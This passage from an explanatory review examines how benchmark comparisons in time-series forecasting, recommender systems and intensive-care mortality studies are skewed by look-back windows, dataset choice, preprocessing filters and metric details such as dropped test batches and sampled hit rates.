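| DLinear | 0.775 | 1.002 | 0.958 | **0.297** | 0.845 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.600 | 0.479 |
| iTransformer | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.638 | **0.386** |
| TimeXer | **0.697** | **0.898** | **0.868** | 0.581 | 0.442 |

DLinear's error on these data is 2.21 at 336 steps and 0.57 at 720. Error normally grows with the forecast horizon, so the figure at 336 looks more like the result of an unlucky choice of settings than a lasting weakness of the model. Without the 336-step figure, DLinear moves from last of the four to first, with about half the error of the runner-up.

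Readers can partly protect themselves by checking results at the horizon they need instead of the average. This does not help if a team designed its model around the four customary horizons, and *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that leaderboard gains may reflect specialisation in particular benchmark settings.

### How much history each model gets

A longer look-back window usually lowers a model's error, up to a point. *TA-SparseMG* (2026) reports that its model's average error fell about 19%, from 0.354 to 0.287, when the window grew from 96 to 720 steps with everything else fixed. *A Unified Frequency Domain Decomposition Framework* (2025) reports smaller gains for another model, from 0.439 to 0.414 on ETTh1 and from 0.245 to 0.224 on Weather, before the gains levelled off. In *LETS Forecast* (2025), errors fell until the window reached about 512 steps and then rose, which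 the paper attributes to old data that no longer resemble the present.

These gains are as large as many of the improvements claimed for new methods. With the window fixed at 512 steps, *SteerCast* beats its three rivals by 2.7% to 5.3% on average. An author could get a margin that large just by using a longer window than the competing methods.

One remedy is to give every model the same input window, and for several years many teams used 96 steps. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this favours one family of models. *Channel-independent* models, such as PatchTST and DLinear, forecast each variable from its own past, while *channel-dependent* models, such as iTransformer, also use the other variables.

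Suppose a weather station records temperature, air pressure and wind every ten minutes. An input window of 96 steps covers 16 hours, so a channel-independent model, which forecasts temperature from past temperatures alone, gets less than one full daily cycle. A channel-dependent model has the same short history but can also use the falling pressure and the change in wind. With a window of 336 steps, or 56 hours, the channel-independent model gets two full daily cycles and needs the other variables much less.

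Giving every model the same input window can put a baseline such as DLinear at a disadvantage. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced DLinear in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* to challenge the Transformers, and warned that it learns too little from windows shorter than 336 steps. Later teams still ran it at 96 to match the other models. On Weather at a horizon of 96, the papers that used common settings report an error of about 0.196 for DLinear, and those that tuned it report 0.176. In the *There are no Champions* experiments, tuning reduced the error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, though part of that improvement comes from settings other than the window.

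#### Letting every model choose its window

Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the window for every model instead. They tested six designs, each in a channel-independent and a channel-dependent version where possible, for ten variants in all. For every variant, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials in which the window could be 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps, and they averaged results over five seeds. They used the field's seven usual datasets, which are the four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Traffic.

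Tuning selected a 96-step input window in only 11% of cases for the channel-independent models, but a 96- or 192-step window in 55% of cases for the channel-dependent ones. With tuned windows, the channel-independent PatchTST had the best average rank, 2.14 out of ten, and the channel-independent version of TSMixer came second with 2.71. iTransformer, whose paper had popularised the 96-step window, averaged 5.86. In comparisons between the two versions of the same design, the channel-independent version won 21 of 28.

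The ranking can also change within one family of models. On the Weather dataset, Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with 96 steps of history but lost to it with 336, although both are channel-dependent. The team tuned the other settings separately for each input length, so the reversal is not simply due to settings that suited one length.

Some of the differences behind these ranks are tiny, such as PatchTST's 0.422 against DLinear's 0.423 on ETTh1. Where models ran out of memory on Electricity and Traffic, the team filled some gaps with figures from the TimeMixer paper, which makes the comparison slightly less equal. A short input window also hurts models that aren't channel-independent. For example, iTransformer's average error on the ETT data was 0.383 in its original paper and 0.344 after Brigato and colleagues tuned it, though the two set-ups differ slightly.

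#### Tuning one's own model and not the others

The least defensible approach is to tune the input length for a new model while leaving its rivals at a fixed one. Abdelmalak and colleagues report that the IRPA paper tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for its own model and left every rival at 96. They add that many recent papers report gains over PatchTST while keeping it on a short window. The practice can favour simple models too. By their account, DLinear had 336 steps of history in its original comparison, while the Transformers had a default of 96.

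Baczek and colleagues point out that a team has little incentive to reproduce other people's results within its own training set-up, which can put the reference models at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. Copying the rivals' published figures is less work, and *LETS Forecast* does this for a comparison with tuned input windows. Copying is reasonable if the earlier team searched as widely, but the reader then has to check two papers.

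*PHAT* (2026) says that letting each model choose its input window gives a fuller picture of what it can do, while a fixed window removes the worry that some models have used more history than others. The paper tunes the window in its main experiments and reports that its model is still the best in an added comparison with equal windows. On the influenza data in that comparison, however, TimeMixer has a lower error than the paper's model (2.015 against 2.062).

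Equal windows make sense for someone with only four days of readings from a new sensor. Most of the standard datasets cover a year or more, and a user with that much data has no reason to hide most of it from the model. Tuned windows therefore seem the better default, and a fixed-length comparison is a useful addition when the paper states what situation it represents. *Time Series Library* (2023), a widely used code collection, split its leaderboard in March 2024 into one list for windows of 96 time steps and another for tuned windows.

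### Which datasets count, and how

Errors differ far more between datasets than between models. In the *There are no Champions* results, the five models' squared errors on MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, range from 1.69 to 4.59, while four of the five are close to 0.01 on BenzeneConcentration. In an average over all 14 datasets, MotorImagery alone accounts for 41% of DLinear's error.

iTransformer leads on that overall average with 0.570, and TimeXer is second with 0.712. Without MotorImagery the figures are 0.483 and 0.486, so nearly the whole lead has gone. If one takes the best of the three seeds instead of their mean, TimeXer moves ahead, with 0.473 against 0.477. TimeMixer's overall average is 2,408, because of the failed training at one horizon on Exchange.

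MotorImagery is still worth keeping. iTransformer's error there is less than half that of the next-best model, which is useful to know for anyone who forecasts brain signals. The preprint recommends looking for more datasets that separate models this clearly, since it found only two among the 14. But a reader who sees only the average will mistake a large advantage on one dataset for a general one.

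#### Averaging ranks instead of errors

Researchers can avoid the problem of scale by ranking the models on each dataset and averaging the ranks, but the result then depends on which models are compared. To show how easily a new model can appear to be the best, the team built iPatch by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. Before they added it, iTransformer shared the best average rank for squared error, 2.93 among five models. Afterwards, with its forecasts unchanged, iTransformer shared the worst, 3.71 among six, because iPatch beat it on 11 of the 14 datasets.

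iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, and the second-lowest average error, which in most papers would be enough to announce a new state of the art. The team then applied the *Friedman test*, which measures whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

$N$ is the number of datasets, $k$ the number of models, and $R_j$ the average rank of model $j$. If all the models are equally good, each average rank is close to $(k+1)/2$ and the bracket is close to zero. With 14 datasets and six models, the statistic must exceed about 11 to be significant at the usual 5% level. It was 1.14 (p = 0.95), so these ranks are about as similar as one would expect from six equally good models.

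The preprint does find that iPatch beats its parent model, iTransformer, with 11 wins out of 14 (p = 0.05). Even this is weak evidence, because the team compared 15 pairs of models in the same way, and one result at that level is close to what chance alone would produce.

#### Four datasets or one

A model's share of wins depends on what counts as one dataset. The four ETT sets come from two sites, each recorded both hourly and every 15 minutes. The original iTransformer paper averaged the four into a single entry, which raised iTransformer's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%, according to *There are no Champions*.

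A hypothetical model that loses on all four ETT sets and wins on three others has won three of seven comparisons, or 43%. If the ETT sets are merged into one, it has won three of four, or 75%. Merging them is defensible because otherwise two sites count as four datasets. Keeping them separate is also defensible because a model may do well on hourly data and badly on quarter-hourly data. But an author can choose between the two after seeing which result looks better, and readers cannot tell when this has happened.

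The choice of datasets may also explain part of a disagreement between the two main studies. Both tuned the look-back window, but Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that PatchTST is still the best model, while Brigato and colleagues, who used twice as many datasets, conclude that no model is best. In the latter's preprint, each of the five models has the lowest average squared error on at least two of the 14 datasets. PatchTST wins on ETTh1, ETTm1 and PedestrianCounts, and TimeXer wins on Weather, Exchange and TDBrain, another set of brain recordings. An author who tested on only one of these two groups of datasets could present its winner as clearly the best model.

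The choice of datasets cannot explain all of the disagreement. On ETTm2, averaged over the same four horizons, PatchTST's error is 0.156 in one study and 0.258 in the other. Tuning is unlikely to produce so large a gap, so the two teams probably used different test periods or scaled the data differently.

#### Datasets that suit one kind of model

Abdelmalak and colleagues also asked why channel-independent models do so well on the standard datasets. They used a test of *Granger causality*, which measures whether adding one variable's past improves a linear forecast of another variable based on its own past. A value near 1 means almost no improvement. With 96 steps of history, the average on the standard datasets was 1.4.

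They then built six datasets from simulations of physical and biological systems, such as a double pendulum, in which each variable drives the others. The average on these datasets was 88.5, and the ranking of models changed almost completely. The table gives average ranks among the ten variants, with windows tuned in both cases.

| | Standard datasets | Simulated systems |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, channel-independent | 2.14 | 5.17 |
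| TSMixer, channel-independent | 2.71 | 8.83 |
| DLinear, channel-independent | 5.43 | 9.83 |
| iTransformer, channel-dependent | 5.86 | 5.17 |
| TimeMixer, channel-dependent | 6.57 | 3.30 |
| Crossformer, channel-dependent | 8.14 | 1.50 |

Crossformer goes from last of the ten to first. The team picked the simulations for their strong links between variables, so it is unsurprising that models built to exploit such links did well, and the result does not establish which family is better on typical real data. It does mean that the standard datasets are a poor guide for users whose variables strongly affect one another. For example, an engineer with a dozen linked sensors on one machine might learn little from PatchTST's lead on household electricity.

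### How far selection alone can go

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets to measure how much an author could gain by choosing datasets with the result in mind. Most studies use four datasets, according to the paper, and there are 715 ways to pick four from 13. Six of the 13 methods (46%) came out best on at least one set of four, and ten (77%) ranked in the top three on at least one.

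Increasing the number of datasets from three to six reduces the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%. This is a relative reduction, so a risk of 50% would fall to 30%. "Wrongly" here means that the choice disagrees with the wider benchmark of 13 datasets, and a different 13 might have a different overall winner.

The ranks of recent deep-learning methods changed more with the choice of datasets than those of classical statistical methods did. A stable rank is not a reason to prefer the classical methods, because a method that is mediocre everywhere also has one. But the difference suggests that readers should be most careful with small selections of datasets in papers on new neural networks, where such selections are most common.

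The study shows what an author could achieve by choosing datasets selectively, but it doesn't measure how many authors do this. An author may use four datasets because the previous paper did, because the others need too much computing time, or because reviewers expect those four. The studies described here had no data on experiments that teams ran but left out, so they can't distinguish deliberate selection from habit.

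Selection can also bias the published results when every team acts honestly. Suppose ten teams each develop a new model, all equally good, and each team tests on four datasets of its choice. Some of the models will happen to do well on their four. Those teams submit papers, while the others go back to work on their models, so the published literature consists of apparent winners. A field could only find out how much this matters if teams announced their datasets and horizons before running the tests, or published all their results.

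Testing on every dataset takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have looked for small sets of datasets that an author does not control. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) compares methods of choosing a few datasets that preserve the ranking from a much larger benchmark. For time-series classification, which assigns a label to a whole series, the best method needed only five of 112 datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full benchmark. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, the methods did little better than choosing at random.

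## How can two papers use the same dataset and still work on different data?

Researchers rarely train a model on a dataset in the form in which its collectors released it. Mancino and colleagues write the preprocessing that comes before the split as a chain of steps applied to the raw records $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}} = \big(P^{(K)}\circ P^{(K-1)}\circ\cdots\circ P^{(1)}\big)(\mathcal{D})$$

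Each $P$ is one preprocessing step, such as removing every user with fewer than five purchases, and the steps run from right to left. The name in a results table refers to the raw dataset $\mathcal{D}$, but the models learn from the preprocessed version $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$. Two papers can therefore both report scores on "Yelp" even though their data have few users in common.

### What can change while the name stays the same

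Two papers that name the same dataset may use different versions of it, and some versions are already filtered when researchers download them. The MovieLens film ratings exist in several releases, and *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) notes that all of them except "Full Latest" leave out users with fewer than 20 ratings. A "5-core" version of the Amazon reviews also circulates, without the least active users and products.

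Inclusion rules determine which cases in a dataset are used. Researchers predicting deaths in intensive care have to choose a minimum age and length of stay, and decide how to handle readmitted patients. Recommender researchers often reduce star ratings to "liked", but their cut-offs differ. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) counts ratings of 3 and above as liked and discards the rest, while Winter's cut-off is 4. A three-star rating is therefore a correct answer in one experiment and absent from the other.

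Teams must also decide how to handle missing values and outliers. In the Portuguese electricity data, a team that keeps the zeros recorded before a client joined rewards models for predicting zero, while a team that drops the client tests on fewer series. A heart rate of 400 in a hospital record is surely an error, but one team may delete it and another may cap it at a plausible maximum.

Averaging readings over longer intervals can remove the hardest part of a task. If a household draws 1, 1, 9 and 1 kilowatts in four quarter-hours, the hourly average is 3, and a model using hourly data never has to predict the spike. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *BITS*, a benchmark for series with readings at uneven intervals, that papers normalise the same data in different ways, which puts their squared errors on different scales.

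Some recommenders also use product photos or descriptions, which researchers first convert into numbers with another model. Mancino and colleagues found 129 paper-dataset pairs with images, and in 19 of them they could not tell how the researchers had converted the images. If one team uses the image network ResNet-50 and another uses VGG-16, part of the difference between their recommenders may come from the image networks.

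### Removing users with few interactions

Recommender researchers usually remove users and items with few interactions, because a model can learn little from them, but the result can depend on which they check first. Suppose the interactions are purchases and the minimum is two. Ana and Cat have each bought a kettle and a lamp, and Ben has bought a kettle and a book. A researcher who checks users first keeps all three people, then removes the book, which leaves five purchases. A researcher who checks items first removes the book, then removes Ben because he has only one purchase left, which leaves two people and four purchases. Both would write that they "removed users and items with fewer than two interactions".

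*Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) found that the size of one Amazon dataset differed by about 22,000 users depending on whether users or items with fewer than five interactions were removed first. It recommends repeating both steps until nothing more drops out, which produces the same dataset, called the *k-core*, whichever step comes first.

The choice of minimum matters more. Winter took reviews from Yelp, a site where people rate local businesses, kept a random 3 million of those rated 4 or above, and then removed users below various minimums. The table shows three of the resulting datasets. Density is the share of all possible user–business pairs that occur in the data.

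| Minimum per user | Users | Businesses | Interactions | Average per user | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 949,214 | 163,998 | 3,000,000 | 3.2 | 0.0019% |
| 5 | 129,820 | 143,934 | 1,730,318 | 13.3 | 0.0093% |
| 20 | 17,652 | 111,692 | 802,206 | 45.4 | 0.0407% |

Keeping only users with at least five interactions removes 86% of the users. The removed users had about one and a half interactions each, so 58% of the interactions remain. A minimum of 20 leaves fewer than 2% of the users.

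Filtering also makes the task easier. If a researcher holds back a fifth of each user's interactions for testing, a model has on average two or three interactions per user to learn from in the unfiltered data and about 36 with a minimum of 20. The filtered data also has more correct answers per user and fewer businesses to choose from. The same program, suggesting businesses at random, would hit a held-back choice about 21 times as often as in the unfiltered data.

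Users with short histories are also harder to predict. Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, found that removing MovieLens users with fewer than 20 ratings discards 42% of the users but only 5% of the ratings. The typical prediction error was 1.03 stars for the removed users and 0.84 for the rest. By a rough calculation, including the removed users would raise the error from 0.84 to about 0.85 if it is averaged over all ratings, but to about 0.92 if it is averaged user by user. The same filter can therefore barely change the reported error or lower it noticeably, depending on how the error is averaged.

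Winter applied the same minimum of 20 ratings per user to MovieLens and lost 85% of the users, twice the share Beel and Brunel lost. The likely reason is the order of the steps. Winter had already discarded the lower ratings and drawn the sample, which cut the average from 102 ratings per user to 11, so many users who had rated well over 20 films fell below the minimum. A description that gave only the minimum would be the same for both experiments.

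### What recommender papers report

In 202 of the 517 papers that Mancino and colleagues surveyed (39%), the researchers either didn't say how they had prepared the interaction data or referred to earlier work without details. Among the identifiable steps, filtering users by activity made up 28.1%, filtering items 25.3%, and converting ratings to "liked" 14.9%. Researchers filtered both users and items in 429 paper-dataset pairs, but almost never stated whether they had repeated the filters until the data met both conditions.

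Mancino and colleagues recorded the type of each step but not its threshold, so any two rows of the Yelp table with a minimum would count as the same practice. Their finding that the average paper used only about two kinds of step is therefore weak evidence that the field has an informal standard. Researchers also disagree on what is normal. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) describes a minimum of three interactions on Amazon data as "standard", while the fairness study uses five. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation on Daraz* (2026), which uses data from an online shop in Bangladesh, requires ten per user and three per item in its main experiment. That keeps 32.8% of the interactions and 4.2% of the users, which the paper lists as a limitation.

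### Does the filter change which method wins?

Winter trained eleven recommendation methods on five datasets, using each dataset unfiltered and with minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions per user. UserKNN, which recommends what similar users liked, performed best at every level on three of the datasets (two of Amazon reviews, and the location check-ins of Gowalla). On Yelp, it performed best on the unfiltered data and at minimums of 50 and 100, but a matrix-factorisation method did better at 5, 10 and 20.

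MovieLens had four winners across the six levels:

| Minimum per user, MovieLens | Best method |
|---|---|
| None | UserKNN |
| 5, 10 and 20 | ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user liked |
| 50 | A list of the most popular films, the same for everyone |
| 100 | DMF, a neural network |

Someone proposing any of these four methods could have chosen a threshold at which it won. The experiment comes from a bachelor's thesis, though, and Winter ran every method with its default settings on a single random split. Tuning might have produced a steadier ranking, and some of the changes in ranking may be noise. According to Winter, a larger study, *A Revisiting Study of Appropriate Offline Evaluation for Top-N Recommendation* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), found that minimums of 5 and 10 produced significantly different rankings on some datasets, including sparse Amazon ones.

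Winter then tested the models trained on filtered data on a test set that included the less active users. The scores of UserKNN and three other older methods fell by about 95%, while some newer methods scored several times higher than before. The thesis takes this as support for the view that newer methods cope better with sparse data, but the second test is weak evidence about the methods. The four older methods whose scores fell all ran in one software library, LensKit, while the older method BPR ran in another, RecBole, and more than doubled its score. A difference in how the two libraries treat users who are missing from the training data could produce the same pattern.

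Filtering can also change which ability a dataset tests. *Does It Look Sequential?* (2024) measures how much a model's accuracy falls when users' histories are shuffled, a sign of how much the order matters. On the Games dataset, accuracy fell by 38% with a minimum of five interactions, but by 6% when the filter removed only users with a single interaction. Many of the other datasets gave stable results, but a team using Games could conclude either that order is very important or that it hardly matters, depending on the filter.

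### Hospital records: rebuilding 28 studies

MIMIC is a database of intensive-care patients at one hospital in Boston, and researchers have long used it to predict which patients will die. Its second release covers 2001 to 2008 and its third continues to 2012. *Reproducibility in critical care* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2017) tested whether readers could reconstruct the patient groups in such studies from the published descriptions alone.

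Johnson and colleagues found 328 studies that used MIMIC, 27 of which had developed a mortality model, and added nine from reference lists. They excluded six studies that used waveform recordings or lacked a common accuracy measure, and two whose selection rules they could not apply. For each of the 38 experiments in the remaining 28 studies, they applied the stated rules to the third release of MIMIC, along with a few basic exclusions such as stays under four hours, and compared the result with the published figures.

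In half of the experiments, the reproduced patient group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. The table shows five examples in which the task was to predict death in hospital.

| Patient group | Patients, published | Patients, rebuilt | Died, published | Died, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the medical unit, stays of 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 | 18,396 | 10.7% | 14.7% |
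| Adults with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% |
| Patients with a code for acute kidney failure | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Group described in a PhD thesis | 10,066 | 10,696 | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Fixed set from a 2012 competition | 4,000 | 4,000 | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Johnson and colleagues count the thesis group among their most faithful reconstructions, because a thesis has room for details that a paper leaves out. Their group is within about 6% of the published size, but the share of patients who died is a third of the published figure, so either the groups contain different patients or the two teams defined death in hospital differently. A matching sample size is weak evidence that two teams have the same data. For the competition, the organisers had released a fixed set of patients, and both the size and the death rate come out close to the published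 figures.

Some of the missing rules probably seemed too obvious to write down. In several studies of death within a year of leaving hospital, the published death rates were at least ten percentage points below those in the rebuilt datasets, probably because the researchers had left out patients who died before discharge. Other rules were ambiguous. "Medical intensive-care patients" can mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and these groups differ.

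The size of the gaps doesn't show that any original study contained an error. Johnson and colleagues did not contact the original researchers, and they used the third release to rebuild studies of the second, though admission times differ slightly between the two. But they also dropped the two studies with the most difficult rules, which makes the sample look easier to reproduce than it was. Only three of the 28 papers had public code.

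They also trained two standard models on each rebuilt group without tuning them. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published result in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting (XGBoost) did so in 82%. These results suggest that the choice of patients and measurements can matter as much as the choice of model. They don't show that the published methods were poor, because the patients were often different.

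#### Shared code for patient groups

Several projects have since tried to replace written descriptions with shared programs. Johnson, Stone and colleagues published common code for extracting data from MIMIC in *The MIMIC Code Repository* (2017). In 2020, Wang, McDermott and colleagues released *MIMIC-Extract*, an open program that turns raw data from MIMIC's third release into tables ready for time-series models. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care* (2023) extends the idea to several databases, making it easier to train a model on one hospital's patients and test it on another's.

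These programs let teams start from the same tables, but the problem remains. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review, still lists opaque preprocessing and inconsistent patient groups among the main obstacles to reproducing MIMIC research. It also mentions frequent sample-size differences of 25% or more, but that figure closely resembles the 2017 result, so it is poor evidence of how large the gaps are today.

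BITS standardises a later stage, after a team has chosen its patients. Yan and colleagues give every model the same normalisation, the same split and the same input and forecast lengths on eleven datasets, including records from intensive care. Earlier papers used varying lengths, and one set-up had models forecast 45 hours from three hours of history. But BITS also has its own inclusion rules. Where samples differ greatly in length, Yan and colleagues keep only a subset of samples and variables, so scores on their version can't be compared with older scores on the full data.

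### Should everyone use the same pipeline?

Many researchers would reply that preprocessing has to fit the application. A model for newborns needs data from different patients than a model for the elderly, and a shop that sends recommendations only to regular customers has good reason to exclude one-time buyers.

Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025) found evidence for this view in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm* by artificially shortening users' histories and looking for the length around which recommendations improved fastest. On Amazon beauty products, this was about four interactions for three simpler methods and about twelve for the sequential model SASRec. A minimum of five interactions per user is therefore enough for the simpler methods but leaves many users with too little history for SASRec. For items, the thresholds ranged from 6 to 15 across datasets and methods. Even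 *From Variability to Stability* (2024), a benchmark with a common procedure for 30 recommendation datasets, uses a minimum of five on most of them and 50 on two very large ones, and sets the cut-off for a "liked" item separately for each dataset.

The argument is sound and rules out a single pipeline for all of applied machine learning. But it does not justify different pipelines for the same dataset and the same stated task, which is the usual situation in the recommender papers. Researchers also rarely give the application as their reason. Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov checked three years of papers from RecSys, the main recommender conference, and found 65 that mentioned filtering. Six explained why they filtered, and none explained the threshold. A fixed pipeline for each task, with a stated reason for any departure from it, would meet the objection without letting every team default to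 its own pipeline.

### What disclosure can repair

If a paper states every step, another team can rebuild the dataset and run its own method on it. Johnson and colleagues found the precise wording "included patients with at least 1 heart rate observation" far more useful than "excluded patients missing data". Code is even better because it determines details that the researchers never thought to specify, such as whether Ben stays in the dataset.

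The same code can also produce different data when run on different releases of a dataset. The second release of MIMIC included scores of how ill each patient was, but the third did not. Researchers can calculate the scores with public code, but other people wrote that code separately, so a rule such as "exclude patients without a score" may select different patients in the two releases. The safest approach is to publish the processed data, as *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* did, along with its code and result files. Where privacy rules forbid this, a list of patient identifiers would at least show which patients were included.

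Disclosing a filter doesn't make existing scores comparable. The paper on the Daraz shop describes its filter fully, but nobody can convert its results into those for a minimum of five, so researchers who used that minimum have to run the experiments again. The description also doesn't show how well the method would serve the 95.8% of users whom the filter removed. Winter recommends using filtered data only as a supplement to the unfiltered version, which would give papers with different filters one result in common. This takes more computing time. Without a minimum, the Yelp sample has 54 times as many users as with a minimum of 20, though less than four times as many interactions.

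## How can the same metric give different numbers?

Two teams can test the same trained model on the same data, with the same split and horizon, and still report different errors. A metric's name doesn't fully specify the calculation, so each team's code determines the rest. In forecasting, a setting that exists only to speed up testing has changed which model ranks first.

### Dropping the last batch

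A program feeds test windows to a model in batches because a graphics processor can handle many at once. The number of windows is rarely a multiple of the batch size, so the last batch is usually incomplete. Many forecasting programs discard it through a setting named "drop last". *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for forecasting methods, measured the effect on ETTh2, the companion dataset to ETTh1.

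The test period has 2,880 hourly readings. With a horizon of 336 steps, this gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows, since the first window takes its input from before the test period. With a batch size of 32, the program fills 79 batches and drops the remaining 17 windows. With a batch size of 512, it fills four batches and drops 497 windows, almost a fifth of the total. The table gives the resulting errors for PatchTST, DLinear and FEDformer, an older Transformer.

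| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | **0.4120** |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | **0.4084** |
| 64 | 49 | **0.3999** | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | **0.3750** | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | **0.3561** | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | **0.3483** | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

The errors fall because the program goes through the windows in date order and so always drops the latest ones, which are hard to predict in this test period. The figures imply that PatchTST's average error on the last 17 windows was about 1.4, more than three times its average over the whole test. Between batch sizes of 1 and 512, the error falls by 17% for PatchTST, 13% for DLinear and 9% for FEDformer. As a result, FEDformer is best when the program drops few windows or none, but PatchTST is best at batch sizes of 64 and above.

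The distortion is larger when teams use different batch sizes for different models. Testing PatchTST in batches of 512 and FEDformer in batches of 32 would make PatchTST's error look 15% lower than FEDformer's, when it is 2% higher on the full test set.

Some code still does this. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) traced the setting to Informer, an early long-horizon Transformer whose code later projects inherited. In September 2026 they checked the official code of 16 projects, most of them for small, efficient forecasters. Six still lose test windows by default: RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. Of these, only RLinear's code dates from before anyone reported the problem.

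The xPatch developers know about the problem, but they keep the setting that drops the last test batch so that their results stay comparable with those published for older models. They point users to separate results without it. *Aurora* (2025) turns the setting off for all the baselines in its experiments. But a team that copies baseline figures from older tables is still using results that leave out some test windows. The effect is greatest on small datasets such as ETTh1 and ETTh2, where the last batch can be a large share of the test set.

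### Errors in which units?

Forecasters usually standardise each channel before training. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, papers on the standard long-horizon datasets also compute their errors on this standardised scale. If $\text{MSE}_c$ is the mean squared error of channel $c$ in its original units and $\sigma_c$ is that channel's standard deviation in the training data, then the published score is

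$$\text{MSE}_{\text{standardised}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{MSE}_c}{\sigma_c^2}$$

Suppose a dataset has two channels, a factory whose hourly consumption has a standard deviation of 100 kilowatt-hours and a restaurant with one of 5. Two invented methods, Cedar and Elm, have the following typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error):

| Invented example | Factory | Restaurant | MSE, original units | MSE, standardised |
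|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 50 | 4 | **1,258** | 0.445 |
| Elm | 60 | 2 | 1,802 | **0.260** |

Cedar wins in kilowatt-hours because the factory dominates the average. Elm wins on the standardised scale because it halves the restaurant's error. A supplier who buys power for both customers would prefer Cedar, while someone who sells each customer a forecast might prefer Elm. (Whether average error is the right goal at all is a separate question.)

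The standardised score also depends on the training period, because $\sigma_c$ is computed from it. If one team trains on 60% of a series and another on 70%, and the standard deviation is 10% higher over the longer period, the second team's score for identical forecasts will be 17% lower. A reader who has only the average over all channels cannot undo the scaling.

### A percentage error with several formulas

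Percentage errors avoid the problem of units, since an error of 10% means much the same for a factory and a restaurant. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the true value. Roque and colleagues ranked their 13 forecasting methods with the version from the M4 forecasting competition:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}200\%\cdot\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

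Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) has a factor of 200% because it divides each error by the average of the actual and forecast values, which is half their sum. If a shop sells 100 loaves and the forecast was 150, the error is 50/125, or 40%. Some versions use a factor of 100% instead, which gives 20%. This halves every method's score, so the ranking within one paper doesn't change, but a reader comparing two papers could mistake the difference for a large improvement. Other versions leave out the absolute values in the denominator. That makes no difference for loaf counts, which are never negative, but for temperatures near zero it can produce enormous or negative percentages.

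A less visible choice concerns days on which both the forecast and the true value are zero, so that the formula gives 0/0. One program may count such a day as a perfect forecast and another may leave it out. Suppose a shop sells a rare spare part, with no sales on eight days out of ten and four sales on each of the other two:

| Invented example | 0/0 counts as 0% | 0/0 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecast 0 | **40%** | 200% |
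| Always forecast 1 | 184% | **184%** |

The forecasts are the same in both columns, but the winner is different. Always forecasting 1 never produces 0/0, so its score stays at 184%. Always forecasting 0 produces 0/0 on eight days, which count as perfect in one column and as missing in the other.

### Ranking against a sample of rivals

Recommender researchers often report a hit rate, the share of users for whom the right item appears among a method's first ten suggestions. Computing it exactly means scoring every item in the catalogue for every user. To save time, many researchers instead rank the right item against a small random sample of others, often 100.

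If a method puts the right item in position $r$ among $n$ items, and the researcher samples $m$ rivals, the item's average position in the sample is

$$1 + m\,\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

An item ranked 100th out of 10,000 has 99 items above it, about 1% of the catalogue. A random sample of 100 other items will contain about one of those 99, so the item's average position in the sampled ranking is $1 + 100 \times 99/9{,}999 \approx 2$. A user shown ten suggestions from the full catalogue would not see the item, but the sampled test counts it as a top-ten hit almost every time.

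The order of methods can also change. Suppose Method A ranks the right item 100th for every user, while Method B ranks it 5th for 20% of users and 5,000th for the rest.

| Invented example | Hit rate, all 10,000 items | Hit rate, 100 sampled rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0% | about 100% |
| Method B | **20%** | about 20% |

Method A wins the sampled test by a wide margin, although only Method B helps users. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, Krichene and Rendle (2020) proved that such reversals can occur even on average over many samples, so repeating the test does not remove them. The smaller the sample, the less the score depends on the top of the list. They advise ranking all items where possible. Sampled and full hit rates have the same name, and readers cannot tell how far apart they are if a paper omits the sample size.

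### Rewarding random alarms

An anomaly detector marks each time step as normal or abnormal, for example in readings from a pump. Researchers score it with F1, which combines correct alarms ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and missed abnormal steps ($FN$):

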